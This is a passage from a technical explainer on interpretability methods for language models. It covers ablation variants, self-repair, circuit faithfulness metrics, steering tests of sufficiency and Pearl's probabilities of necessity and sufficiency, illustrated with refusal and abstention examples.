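Ablating a feature means replacing its value with another, because the network still needs some number to compute with. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) distinguishes two ways this can hurt performance. The model loses the information that the original value carried (*deletion*), and it receives a new value that may resemble a different input or be inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations (*spoofing*). A necessity test should measure only the effect of deletion.

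Zero ablation and mean ablation insert a fixed value. *Resample ablation* inserts the component's value on another input chosen at random. All three remove everything the component knew about the current prompt, but they spoof to different degrees. Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which searches for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; A←a), M(x)).

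Here M(x) is the model's output on prompt x, M(x; A←a) is its output with component A held at a, and L measures how much the two differ. No method that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than holding A at the constant that minimises average L. If a method picks its replacement at random, its expected damage is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Any extra damage from another method must therefore be spoofing.

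Li and Janson found that spoofing caused most of the measured effect when they ablated attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. A researcher using zero ablation would therefore have overestimated a typical component's importance about ninefold.

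A dataset used to choose a replacement value by averaging or optimising needs to include prompts that don't show the behaviour. Otherwise, the replacement can preserve the signal that the ablation is meant to remove. In the earlier example of four prompts, a feature had the values 6.4 and 9.2 on the harmful prompts and 3.0 and 2.6 on the harmless ones. The average over the harmful prompts is 7.8. If 7.8 replaced the feature's value on those prompts, it would still indicate a harmful prompt, and the model would presumably go on refusing even if it relied heavily on the feature. Optimal ablation would fail in the same way, because on prompts that the model always refuses, the constant that least disrupts the model's behaviour is one that leads it to refuse.

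Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. If a feature has the value a on one prompt and a* on a matched prompt of the opposite class, replacing a with v amounts to a *dose* of

λ = (2v − a − a*) / (a − a*).

A dose of +1 leaves the feature alone, 0 puts it halfway between the two classes, and −1 gives it the other prompt's value. For the harmful prompts in the example, each paired with a harmless one, the doses are:

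| Replacement value | Values 6.4 and 3.0 | Values 9.2 and 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +1 | +1 |
| Average of all four prompts (5.3) | +0.35 | −0.18 |
| The harmless prompt's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2.8 | −1.8 |

Zero ablation pushes the feature's value well past its value on the harmless prompt, and further on one pair than on the other. Mean ablation is roughly neutral on average, but it leaves some of the signal in one prompt and slightly reverses it in the other. A researcher who reports only "we ablated the feature" has therefore intervened differently on different prompts without choosing how. Copying the value from a matched prompt at least makes the size of the change a deliberate choice. It is also one half of an interchange experiment, and the other half tests sufficiency.

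### Deleting something else for comparison

A random control tests whether a similar edit elsewhere would have had the same effect. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used one in a study of Llama-3.3-70B. The model received 100 requests that conflicted mildly with its trained values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It answered some and responded to 42 with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali split the requests in half, used one half to compute a difference-in-means direction for asking clarifying questions, and deleted that direction at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other half. Jalal-Kamali then repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

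| Requests tested | Intact model | Direction deleted | Random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 21 clarifying questions | 9 | 19 |
| Other 50 | 23 clarifying questions | 5 | 23 |

The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 would mean they were identical), so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of requests. Every condition used the same requests, so cases can be counted one by one. Deleting the feature stopped 14 of the 21 clarifying questions in one half and 18 of the 23 in the other. The feature was therefore necessary on 32 of 44 requests, or 73 per cent, by the prompt-by-prompt definition. On two requests, the deletion made the model ask a question that it had not asked before.

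Deleting the random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies, and Jalal-Kamali argues from this that the control had an effect but left the behaviour intact. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the model always chose its most probable next token, and under that rule one tiny disturbance can alter every word that follows. A random direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions also tends to carry much less of the variation in the activations than a direction chosen because it separates two groups of prompts, so deleting it is a smaller edit.

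Jiang's controls address this problem by deleting random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction, to within 20 per cent. This reduced relative accuracy by at most 0.004 in any of 32 comparisons, so where deleting the probe's direction did damage, the amount of variation removed was not the reason. Measuring variation can also expose a meaningless null result. In Mamba-130M, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction for parity than along a random one, and deleting it reduced accuracy by only 0.02 per cent. Deleting a larger subspace at the same layer removed almost all of the accuracy, so the first result was not evidence that the model did not use parity.

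A random control is less useful for distinguishing targeted damage from general damage as the deletion grows. In the small Transformer that tracked brackets, Jiang's erasure removed 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions, and random deletions of that size caused a drop of 0.59. Deleting only 32 directions caused a drop of 0.83 when they were the probe's and 0.04 when they were random, so the two kinds of damage were easy to separate.

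### Redundancy and self-repair

Even a clean and complete deletion can leave a behaviour in place because the model has more support for that behaviour than it needs. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small in the task of choosing between two names, and found latents that responded strongly when a particular name was the right answer. Deleting one lowered the model's preference for that name by about 0.7 logits. (A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.) The average preference for the right name was about 3.7 logits, so losing 0.7 rarely changed the answer. When Munigety deleted fifteen of these latents together, the model still chose the right name on 98.4 per cent of prompts.

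Munigety concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but are not necessary, even together, and that the network has redundant routes. The evidence for this is good for single latents but weaker for the joint deletion. Each latent serves mainly one of sixteen names, so deleting all fifteen removes perhaps one that matters on any given prompt. The fifteen also account for only 31 per cent of the variation in the activations. A stronger test would delete everything that carries the name in a given prompt.

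Redundant components contribute even when nothing is deleted, whereas in *self-repair* other components change their contributions after a deletion. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would have been an obvious explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the effect for many individual attention heads in later layers, though the repair was only partial.

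*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much simple ablation can understate the importance of attention heads when other heads compensate. Removing the three heads that normally supply the name in GPT-2 small lowered the model's preference for it only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the main heads and held the backups at their values from the intact run, the preference fell by a further 0.57 logits. The total drop was about 0.85 logits, three times what simple ablation shows. Halpern's definition of causation calls for this experiment when a cause has a backup.

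Finding the backups is hard without removing the main components first. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if a researcher measures each one only in the intact model: both have no effect when deleted. Their solution is to delete each candidate twice, once with the main set S in place and once without it, and to calculate

growth = (effect of deleting the candidate after S) − (effect of deleting it with S in place).

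On this measure, an irrelevant head scores zero and a backup head scores above zero. In GPT-2 small, it ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. It requires the researcher to know the main components already.

Some of what looks like repair comes from components that were working against the behaviour all along. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in the same task to two heads that normally push down the name the model is about to choose. With the main heads gone, they have less to push against. Ahmad and colleagues generalise this explanation. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict, and varied the dose applied to them. The contribution E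 of a later component was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ,

where b is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons and γ is fixed. This held for 68 of the 81 directions they tested, and 52 of those had a negative γ, which makes them *counterweights*. As the main signal weakens, so does a counterweight's opposition to it, and if the signal reverses, opposing it means supporting the right answer. Nothing has to detect the damage and switch on.

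This probably explains a good deal of self-repair, but the evidence comes from one true-or-false task and the names task, and the straight line was reliable only for doses between −1 and +1. Whether a counterweight or a backup reduces the effect of the deletion matters for safety, because a backup gives the model a second way of producing the behaviour, while with a counterweight it may have none. Simple ablation understates the main component's role in both cases and cannot distinguish them. Even a deletion that stops the behaviour may not stop it permanently. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) reports that holding the identified features down does not guarantee that the behaviour is gone.

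### Parts that every task needs

A component may have no particular connection to a behaviour even if ablating it stops the behaviour, ablating a random component does not, and no backup takes over. Some parts of a model are necessary for almost everything it does. For example, deleting a layer that the model needs to write coherent sentences will stop it from refusing, but also from translating French. A random control doesn't rule this out, since most randomly chosen components matter less than the ones every task relies on.

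Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for it directly. They studied *circuits*, sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a task, in five models and six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task they selected the 10 per cent of units with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these selections. They then measured three things:

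- *Consistency* is the average share of an example's own selection that belongs to the task's circuit.
- *Necessity* is how much more accuracy the model loses when they delete the circuit than when they delete a random set of the same size and composition, as a share of intact accuracy.
- The *specificity gap* is the accuracy lost on a task when they delete its own circuit, minus the average loss on that task when they delete the circuits of the other five.

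Suppose deleting the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and deleting each of the other circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The gap is 2 points. The addition circuit is then necessary for addition, but so is nearly every other circuit. The two figures in each cell below come from two methods of estimating importance.

| Units in the circuit | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
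|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Single neurons in MLP blocks | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Circuits built from whole components were stable across examples and mostly passed the necessity test, but deleting another task's circuit did almost as much harm. The circuits overlapped heavily, even between unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Circuits built from neurons were far more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next, so these circuits do little to explain how the model performs the task in general.

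A necessity result can therefore depend on the size of the unit. Using SAE latents as the unit may not help much. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits of latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent. Some tasks were exceptions. Deleting the whole components found only in the addition circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks, so a specific mechanism can exist at that level. The logic task had a consistent circuit that was barely necessary.

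Li and Subramani note that their findings apply less directly to edits of a single direction than to the deletion of whole components. But a single direction can still affect more than one behaviour. Projecting out a direction for refusal might also damage the model's ability to follow instructions, and deleting directions found for other behaviours might also stop refusal. Checking for this requires measuring what else the model loses when the refusal direction is deleted, and how often it still refuses when each of the other directions is deleted instead.

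## Steering, installing and isolating a feature: three tests of sufficiency

Deleting a feature can show that a behaviour depends on it, but not that the feature is enough to produce the behaviour. Steering is the easiest test of sufficiency because it requires only a direction and a strength, whereas installation requires matched prompts and isolation requires a way of disabling the rest of the network. Zhao gives the usual interpretation, which is that steering suggests a feature is sufficient in a context, just as ablation suggests it is necessary on a distribution. How strongly steering supports sufficiency depends on the steering strength needed to produce the behaviour.

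### Pushing a latent past its natural range

In 2025, Javier Ferrando and colleagues described two SAE latents that respond to names in the small model Gemma 2 2B. One is more active on films, songs, cities and basketball players that the model can recall facts about, and the other on those it can't. Steering with the second, the unknown-entity latent, made the model decline to answer questions. An obvious interpretation is that the model uses this latent to detect when it can't recall the relevant facts.

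Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested that interpretation. They count a reply as *knowledge abstention* if it gives no real answer and instead expresses uncertainty, claims inability, declines, or disputes that the thing exists. First they repeated the steering on 400 questions about unfamiliar names, adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself. Abstention rose from 33 to 79 per cent. (String matching would have put the second figure at 92 per cent.)

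They then took 400 new questions and set the latent to a chosen value at one token, the last token of the name.

| Value of the latent | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of the natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches | 49.0% |

The natural value added 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The value that added 12 points was almost four times the highest value in any unedited run. The single-token edit also did much less than the published steering, although both moved the latent to about the same value. The published steering edited every token from the name to the end of the prompt, so much of its effect probably came from the later tokens.

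Steering therefore shows that changing the latent can control abstention, which is useful to someone who wants the model to abstain more often, but it does not show that the latent's ordinary values play any role in abstention. Steering experiments also often use extreme values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

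### Dormant pathways

Steering a feature to an extreme value can produce a behaviour by a route the model never normally uses. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(f − 50), where f is a feature that never exceeds 32 on ordinary inputs, and the unit's output promotes refusal. The unit is off on all ordinary inputs, so it never contributes to the model's normal refusals. Steering f to 100 turns the unit on, and the model refuses.

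Staying within the natural range does not remove the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that turns a number x into three hidden units and adds them up with fixed weights:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit holds a copy of x that nothing uses, so it is *causally disconnected*. The second is *dormant* because it is zero on every input, although it could change the output if it were active. Only the third passes x on.

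Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units, and copy its value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The projections are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the edit adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0):

(1, 0, 1) → (3, 2, 1), y = 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The output is exactly what x = 5 would give, so v passes the installation test. But the third unit still holds 1. The disconnected unit made the projections differ, and the dormant unit let that difference affect the output. No ordinary input puts a 2 in the second unit, even though the copied projection was itself a value that an ordinary input produces.

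Difference-in-means vectors can cause the same trouble. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four inputs and three units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if any unit is on, and class B otherwise. Class A could stand for refusing and class B for answering. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

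| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the vector switches both B activations to class A, but one switches only because of u₃, which is off for every natural activation. Someone who looked only at the output would count both as successes. When Grant and colleagues moved the edited activations to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, the effect disappeared. They also show that an edit can look harmless on one set of prompts but leave the network closer to an unrelated change of behaviour on others.

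Makelov and colleagues found signs of a dormant pathway in GPT-2 small on the names task. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that would switch the model's answer when they swapped its value between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. Patching the best direction removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction from the residual stream reversed the preference on average, even when they reduced it in the same way. They argue that residual stream edits are less prone to the problem.

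Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions and regard them as ordinary discoveries about representations spread over many units. They note that patching in the MLP layer changed at most 4.2 per cent of the model's answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also apply the reduction to the third unit of the toy network, which actually transmits x. Its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the correct direction looks illusory too.

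That calculation uses a vector much shorter than length one. When rescaled to length one, the readable part recovers the whole effect, but so does the readable part of v, since both point along (0, 2, 1). So the reduction can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network at either scale. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in this network depend on the choice of coordinates, and that a rotation would make v look like the true direction. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

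The comparison with the whole layer is stronger evidence. But the layer could still contain two real signals that cancel out, which the patch separated. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. Either way, the patch made the layer pass on information that the layer as a whole does not normally pass on.

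### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li test sufficiency with values that the feature takes on real inputs, and they measure the result against the difference that the model shows naturally. Let c₁ be a prompt on which the behaviour is expected, such as a question about an unfamiliar film, and c₀ a matched prompt about a familiar one. Z₁ and Z₀ are the feature's natural values on the two prompts, and Y(c, z) is the behaviour on prompt c with the feature set to z. The *natural contrast* is

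Δ = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)].

Installation and removal are then fractions of it:

ρ_install = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

ρ_remove = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

An installation fraction of 1 means that the copied value alone reproduces the average behaviour on the other prompts. For *rescue*, the researcher disturbs the model upstream on c₁, so that both the feature and the behaviour change, and then restores the feature's natural value downstream. If Y_U is the behaviour after the disturbance and Y_UR the behaviour after the restoration, then

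ρ_rescue = average of [Y_UR − Y_U] / average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U].

Che and Li measure sufficiency by installation. They measure how much the model uses the feature by the larger of removal and rescue, because removal can miss a redundant feature and rescue can miss one that works only together with something the disturbance destroyed.

They computed a difference-in-means direction between known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B and another in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the number of abstentions in each run.

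| Run | Llama, 400 pairs | Gemma, 148 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Known name, unedited | 120 | 45 |
| Known name, unknown name's value installed | 280 | 56 |
| Unknown name, unedited | 299 | 86 |
| Unknown name, known name's value copied in | 287 | 61 |
| Unknown name, disturbed upstream | 249 | 64 |
| Unknown name, disturbed, then feature restored | 262 | 66 |

In Llama, the natural contrast is 299 − 120 = 179 abstentions. Installing the feature produces 160 of these (0.89), while removing it eliminates only 12 (0.07). Restoring the feature recovers 13 of the 50 abstentions lost to the disturbance (0.26). In Gemma, removal has the larger effect, eliminating 25 of 41 abstentions (0.61), while installation produces 11 of 41 (0.27). Restoring the feature recovers 2 of the 22 lost abstentions.

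The Llama result resembles an OR circuit. The direction's ordinary value is almost enough to make the model abstain, but the model still usually abstains without it, perhaps because other tokens carry the same information or because later components compensate for the edit. The Gemma result resembles an AND circuit, in which abstention depends on both the direction and something else that is missing when the name is familiar.

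### Published features under the same tests

Che and Li ran these tests on the two published latents and on a set of 147 SAE latents that Samuel Marks and colleagues had identified. These agreement latents help Pythia-70M, a very small model, choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The nurse" and "The nurses". They appear twice because Che and Li wrote their values into the model in two ways.

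| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement latents, decoder update | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Agreement latents, encoder-constrained update | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Llama direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity latent | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

The agreement latents come close to being necessary and sufficient, at least for one grammatical choice in a tiny model. Che and Li tested them on 58 groups of nouns they had not used to select the latents. When they exchanged average values instead of matched ones, random sets of latents that fired about as often as the agreement latents moved the model's preference by less than 0.7 logits, out of a natural contrast of 7.3.

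The entity latents account for little of the contrast, and none of their four fractions is distinguishable from zero. But with only 148 pairs, the estimates are rough. The 95 per cent interval for installing the unknown-entity latent runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the latent could account for about a third of the contrast, but not most of it.

A separate experiment gives a clearer result for the known-entity latent. Over 500 pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when a question used a common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare alias, such as BFP4F. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name's last token into the alias prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so that vector contained the relevant information. Copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

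A refusal direction used as a control changed behaviour at ordinary values, which shows that these tests can detect an effect where there is one. Both difference-in-means directions did better than the single latent on at least one test, so the latent's small fractions do not mean that the model has no representation of familiarity.

### Writing a value into the model

A latent's value is something the autoencoder reads from the residual stream, so a researcher who wants to change it has to decide what to do to the stream itself. The *decoder update* adds each latent's own direction in proportion to the desired change:

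h' = h + W_d(z* − z),

where z* contains the requested values and the sum covers only the chosen latents. If the encoder then reads h' again, it will usually not find exactly z*, because the latents' directions overlap. The *encoder-constrained update* instead searches for a change to h after which the encoder reads the requested values to within 0.001.

The second method matched the requested values far more closely but reproduced less of the behaviour. For the agreement latents, installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output, so an edit can produce the requested values at the encoder while changing the stream in a way that ordinary inputs do not.

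Both updates gave the intended verb the higher score on about 99 per cent of pairs, so a yes-or-no measure would not have distinguished them. But the average error in the size of the preference was 0.6 logits with the decoder update and 1.5 with the other.

An edit can also move the residual stream further than the encoder's reading suggests, even when that reading is a natural value for the latent. Adding one unit of the unknown-entity latent's direction raises the reading by only 0.28, so Che and Li had to add about 3.5 units for every unit of change they wanted.

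Che and Li acknowledge that natural values can still combine into an unnatural state. Grant and colleagues give a simple geometric reason. Suppose the activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, even though each coordinate is an ordinary value. In practice, Grant and colleagues found edited activations outside the usual distribution with all three methods they examined, including one that used SAEs. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers. An unusual combination of values can also invalidate a claim about the intermediate steps without invalidating a claim about which direction influences the output.

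Che and Li edit the residual stream, so the construction by Makelov and colleagues doesn't apply directly to their tests. But each fraction they report was measured for one representation, at one place in the network, on one set of tokens, with one update rule and one measure of behaviour. The entity edits changed only a single token, so a low removal fraction there doesn't show that the model could do without the feature everywhere.

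### Running the candidate alone

Isolation comes mainly from research on circuits. The study that mapped the heads behind GPT-2 small's choice between two names, *Interpretability in the Wild*, set three criteria for a circuit that later work has kept or adapted. Let F(C) be the average preference for the right name, in logits, when only circuit C is working, and F(M) the same for the intact model. As *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) defines them:

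- *Faithfulness* requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.
- *Completeness* requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit.
- *Minimality* requires that for every component v there is some set K of other components such that deleting v, after K, changes the circuit's score substantially.

The intact model scored 3.56 and the circuit 3.10, or 87 per cent. Faithfulness thus tests sufficiency in isolation. If a model contains two parallel routes and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them is still perfectly faithful. The completeness test reveals the omission by deleting that route from both the circuit and the model, which leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still works. The minimality test deletes K first to allow for the same redundancy.

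The circuit looked complete when the researchers deleted random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a targeted search for the worst subset turned up one whose deletion made the circuit and the model differ by 3.09 logits, 87 per cent of the original preference. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right name, was within 0.1 logits of the intact model, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. A circuit can evidently be highly faithful without fully explaining how the model works.

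*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several grades of minimality. One requires only that no single component can be removed. Suppose a circuit must reproduce a score of exactly 6, and its three components contribute 6, 3 and −3. The circuit meets this grade because removing any one component changes the score, but removing the last two together leaves it at 6. Stricter grades require that no group of components can be removed, or that no smaller faithful circuit exists at all.

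### Scoring a circuit today

Recent work usually reports faithfulness as a ratio. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is the difference between two answers' logits, N is the intact network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. They give each component outside the circuit the value it would have on a matched prompt, usually one with a different correct answer. An f of 0 means that the circuit does no better than nothing, and 1 means that it does as well as the whole network.

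The ratio f can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that oppose the answer. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims, finding components that help and finding every component that matters. They therefore compute two scores from circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them. The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under the curve of f against size. The *circuit-model distance* is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. An f of 1.25 scores better than an f of 0.75 on the first measure, but they score the same on the second. Someone who wants to know what makes a model refuse might use the first, but the second is safer for describing how the model decides whether to refuse, because it also accounts for components that suppress refusal.

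On the names task in GPT-2 small, the best methods reached a distance of 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On difficult school science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the best distance was 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

The meaning of completeness has changed somewhat. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) computes it with the same ratio but ablates the whole circuit and keeps everything else, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls the equivalent measure "necessity". Ablating the whole circuit is much easier than checking every subset of it, but it is a weaker test.

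### Keeping only some latents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, apply the idea to SAE latents. They study latents that are active both when a model answers a question directly and when it answers after writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. To test whether the shared latents suffice for the direct answer, they take the residual stream at the answer position in one layer, set all the other latents to zero, decode, and put the result back. If p is the probability of the model's original answer, then

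recovery = (p_kept − p_zero) / (p_intact − p_zero),

where p_zero comes from a run with the whole vector at that position set to zero.

Across five models and three sets of questions, average recovery was 1.05 with the shared latents and 0.45 with the same number of latents picked at random from those active in the direct answer. Deleting the shared latents also sharply lowered the probability of the answer, so Wang and colleagues conclude that these latents are both necessary and sufficient.

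The average combines very different results across models. In the two Qwen3 models, random latents recovered between 7 and 14 per cent and the shared ones at least 98 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, random latents already recovered 92 to 94 per cent. This is partly because about 13 of the 18 active latents were shared on one set of questions, so any 13 drawn from the 18 must include at least eight shared ones. Decoding also adds back the autoencoder's constant term b_d, which the zeroed run lacks, and this may account for some of the recovery with either set.

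The test also isolates much less than a circuit experiment does, because it replaces only one vector at one token. The activations at every earlier token remain intact, and later layers can still use them. The result therefore supports a claim about what the answer position has to contain, given that the rest of the model has already processed the question.

### Is it still the same model?

A circuit experiment may disable 99 per cent of a network's connections, so the spoofing that Li and Janson describe for single components can happen almost everywhere at once. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports this objection to replacing disabled parts with their average values, but uses averages anyway and argues that the loss is tolerable.

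The choice of replacement values can determine the result. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that seemingly minor details of the ablation greatly changed the scores, and they point out that these details set the circuit's task. On the names task, for example, if the replacement values come from a sentence with a random name in place of the right one, the circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random one.

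*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests a circuit of heads that let a model pick up a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. How well the circuit worked alone depended on the values that replaced the other heads. In one version of the test, keeping only the circuit worked no better than keeping a random set of heads of the same size, or no heads at all. In another, the replacement values came from other prompts of the same kind. For one type of label, the circuit then fell 0.28 below the intact model's margin of 0.55, compared with 0.65 for the random set and 0.69 with no heads. The circuit contributes something specific, but it is not sufficient on its own even in this more favourable version.

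Changing the prompts can matter as much as changing the replacement. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits made of 5 per cent of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three.

An isolated circuit is best regarded as a different network that shares some of the original model's weights. Its success shows that those components can produce the behaviour when the activations outside the circuit are replaced in one particular way. To show that they produce it in the intact model, a researcher needs evidence that the two networks respond alike. The original completeness test checks this by damaging both in the same way. Running the isolation test with several kinds of replacement value also helps, because a circuit that succeeds with all of them is less likely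 to depend on any one of them.

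## Probabilities of necessity and of sufficiency

Deleting a feature usually stops only some refusals, and installing it causes refusals on only some prompts. In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), Pearl defined three probabilities for mixed results like these. He wrote mainly about diseases and lawsuits, but the definitions require only a binary cause and a binary outcome.

Researchers can define a feature's "on" and "off" states as two chosen values, such as its typical values on harmful and harmless prompts. Let x mean that the feature is on and x′ that it is off (x no longer stands for a prompt). Let y mean that the model refuses and y′ that it answers. A subscript marks an intervention, so y_x means that the model would refuse if a researcher turned the feature on, and y′_x′ means that it would answer if the researcher turned it off.

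- The *probability of necessity* is PN = P(y′_x′ | x, y). Given that the feature was on and the model refused, it is the chance that the model would have answered with the feature off.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is PS = P(y_x | x′, y′). Given that the feature was off and the model answered, it is the chance that the model would have refused with the feature on.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is PNS = P(y_x, y′_x′). It is the chance that the model would refuse a prompt with the feature on and answer it with the feature off.

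Call a prompt *dependent* if the model refuses it with the feature on and answers it with the feature off. PNS is the share of all prompts that are dependent, and it can be split according to the feature's state in the unedited run. If the feature is on for a dependent prompt, the model refuses, so the prompt is among the share P(x, y) of prompts that combine an active feature with a refusal. Dependent prompts make up a fraction PN of these. If the feature is off, the model answers, and dependent prompts make up a fraction PS of the share P(x′, y′). Adding the two gives

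PNS = P(x, y)·PN + P(x′, y′)·PS.

This derivation assumes that setting a feature to the value it already has changes nothing, an assumption Pearl calls consistency. It may hold only roughly for real features, because "on" covers a range of natural values and the researcher has to pick one.

### What two refusal rates can show

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 prompts when a researcher turns the feature on, and 30 of the same 100 when it is turned off. The average effect of the intervention is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Suppose also that the researcher reports only these totals, although they could record both results for each prompt by rerunning the network.

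Many different sets of prompts would produce the same totals. Here are two:

| The model refuses | Feature never prevents refusal | Feature prevents 10 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| either way | 30 | 20 |
| only with the feature on | 60 | 70 |
| only with the feature off | 0 | 10 |
| never | 10 | 0 |
| **Refusals with the feature on** | 90 | 90 |
| **Refusals with the feature off** | 30 | 30 |

Let c be the number of prompts that the model refuses only with the feature off. It refuses 30 prompts with the feature off, so it refuses 30 − c of them either way. It refuses 90 with the feature on, so 90 − (30 − c) = 60 + c prompts are dependent (refused only with the feature on). The model never refuses the remaining 10 − c of the 100 prompts. Neither c nor 10 − c can be negative, so c is between 0 and 10, and PNS is between 0.60 and 0.70.

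PN and PS also depend on which prompts had the feature on to begin with. Suppose the researcher set the feature on or off by tossing a coin for each prompt, so that its state is independent of the prompt's content. The dependent prompts then make up (60 + c)/90 of the refusals with the feature on, so PN is between 0.67 and 0.78. They make up (60 + c)/70 of the answers with the feature off, so PS is between 0.86 and 1.

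The same reasoning works for any pair of refusal rates:

max[0, P(y_x) − P(y_x′)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y_x), P(y′_x′)].

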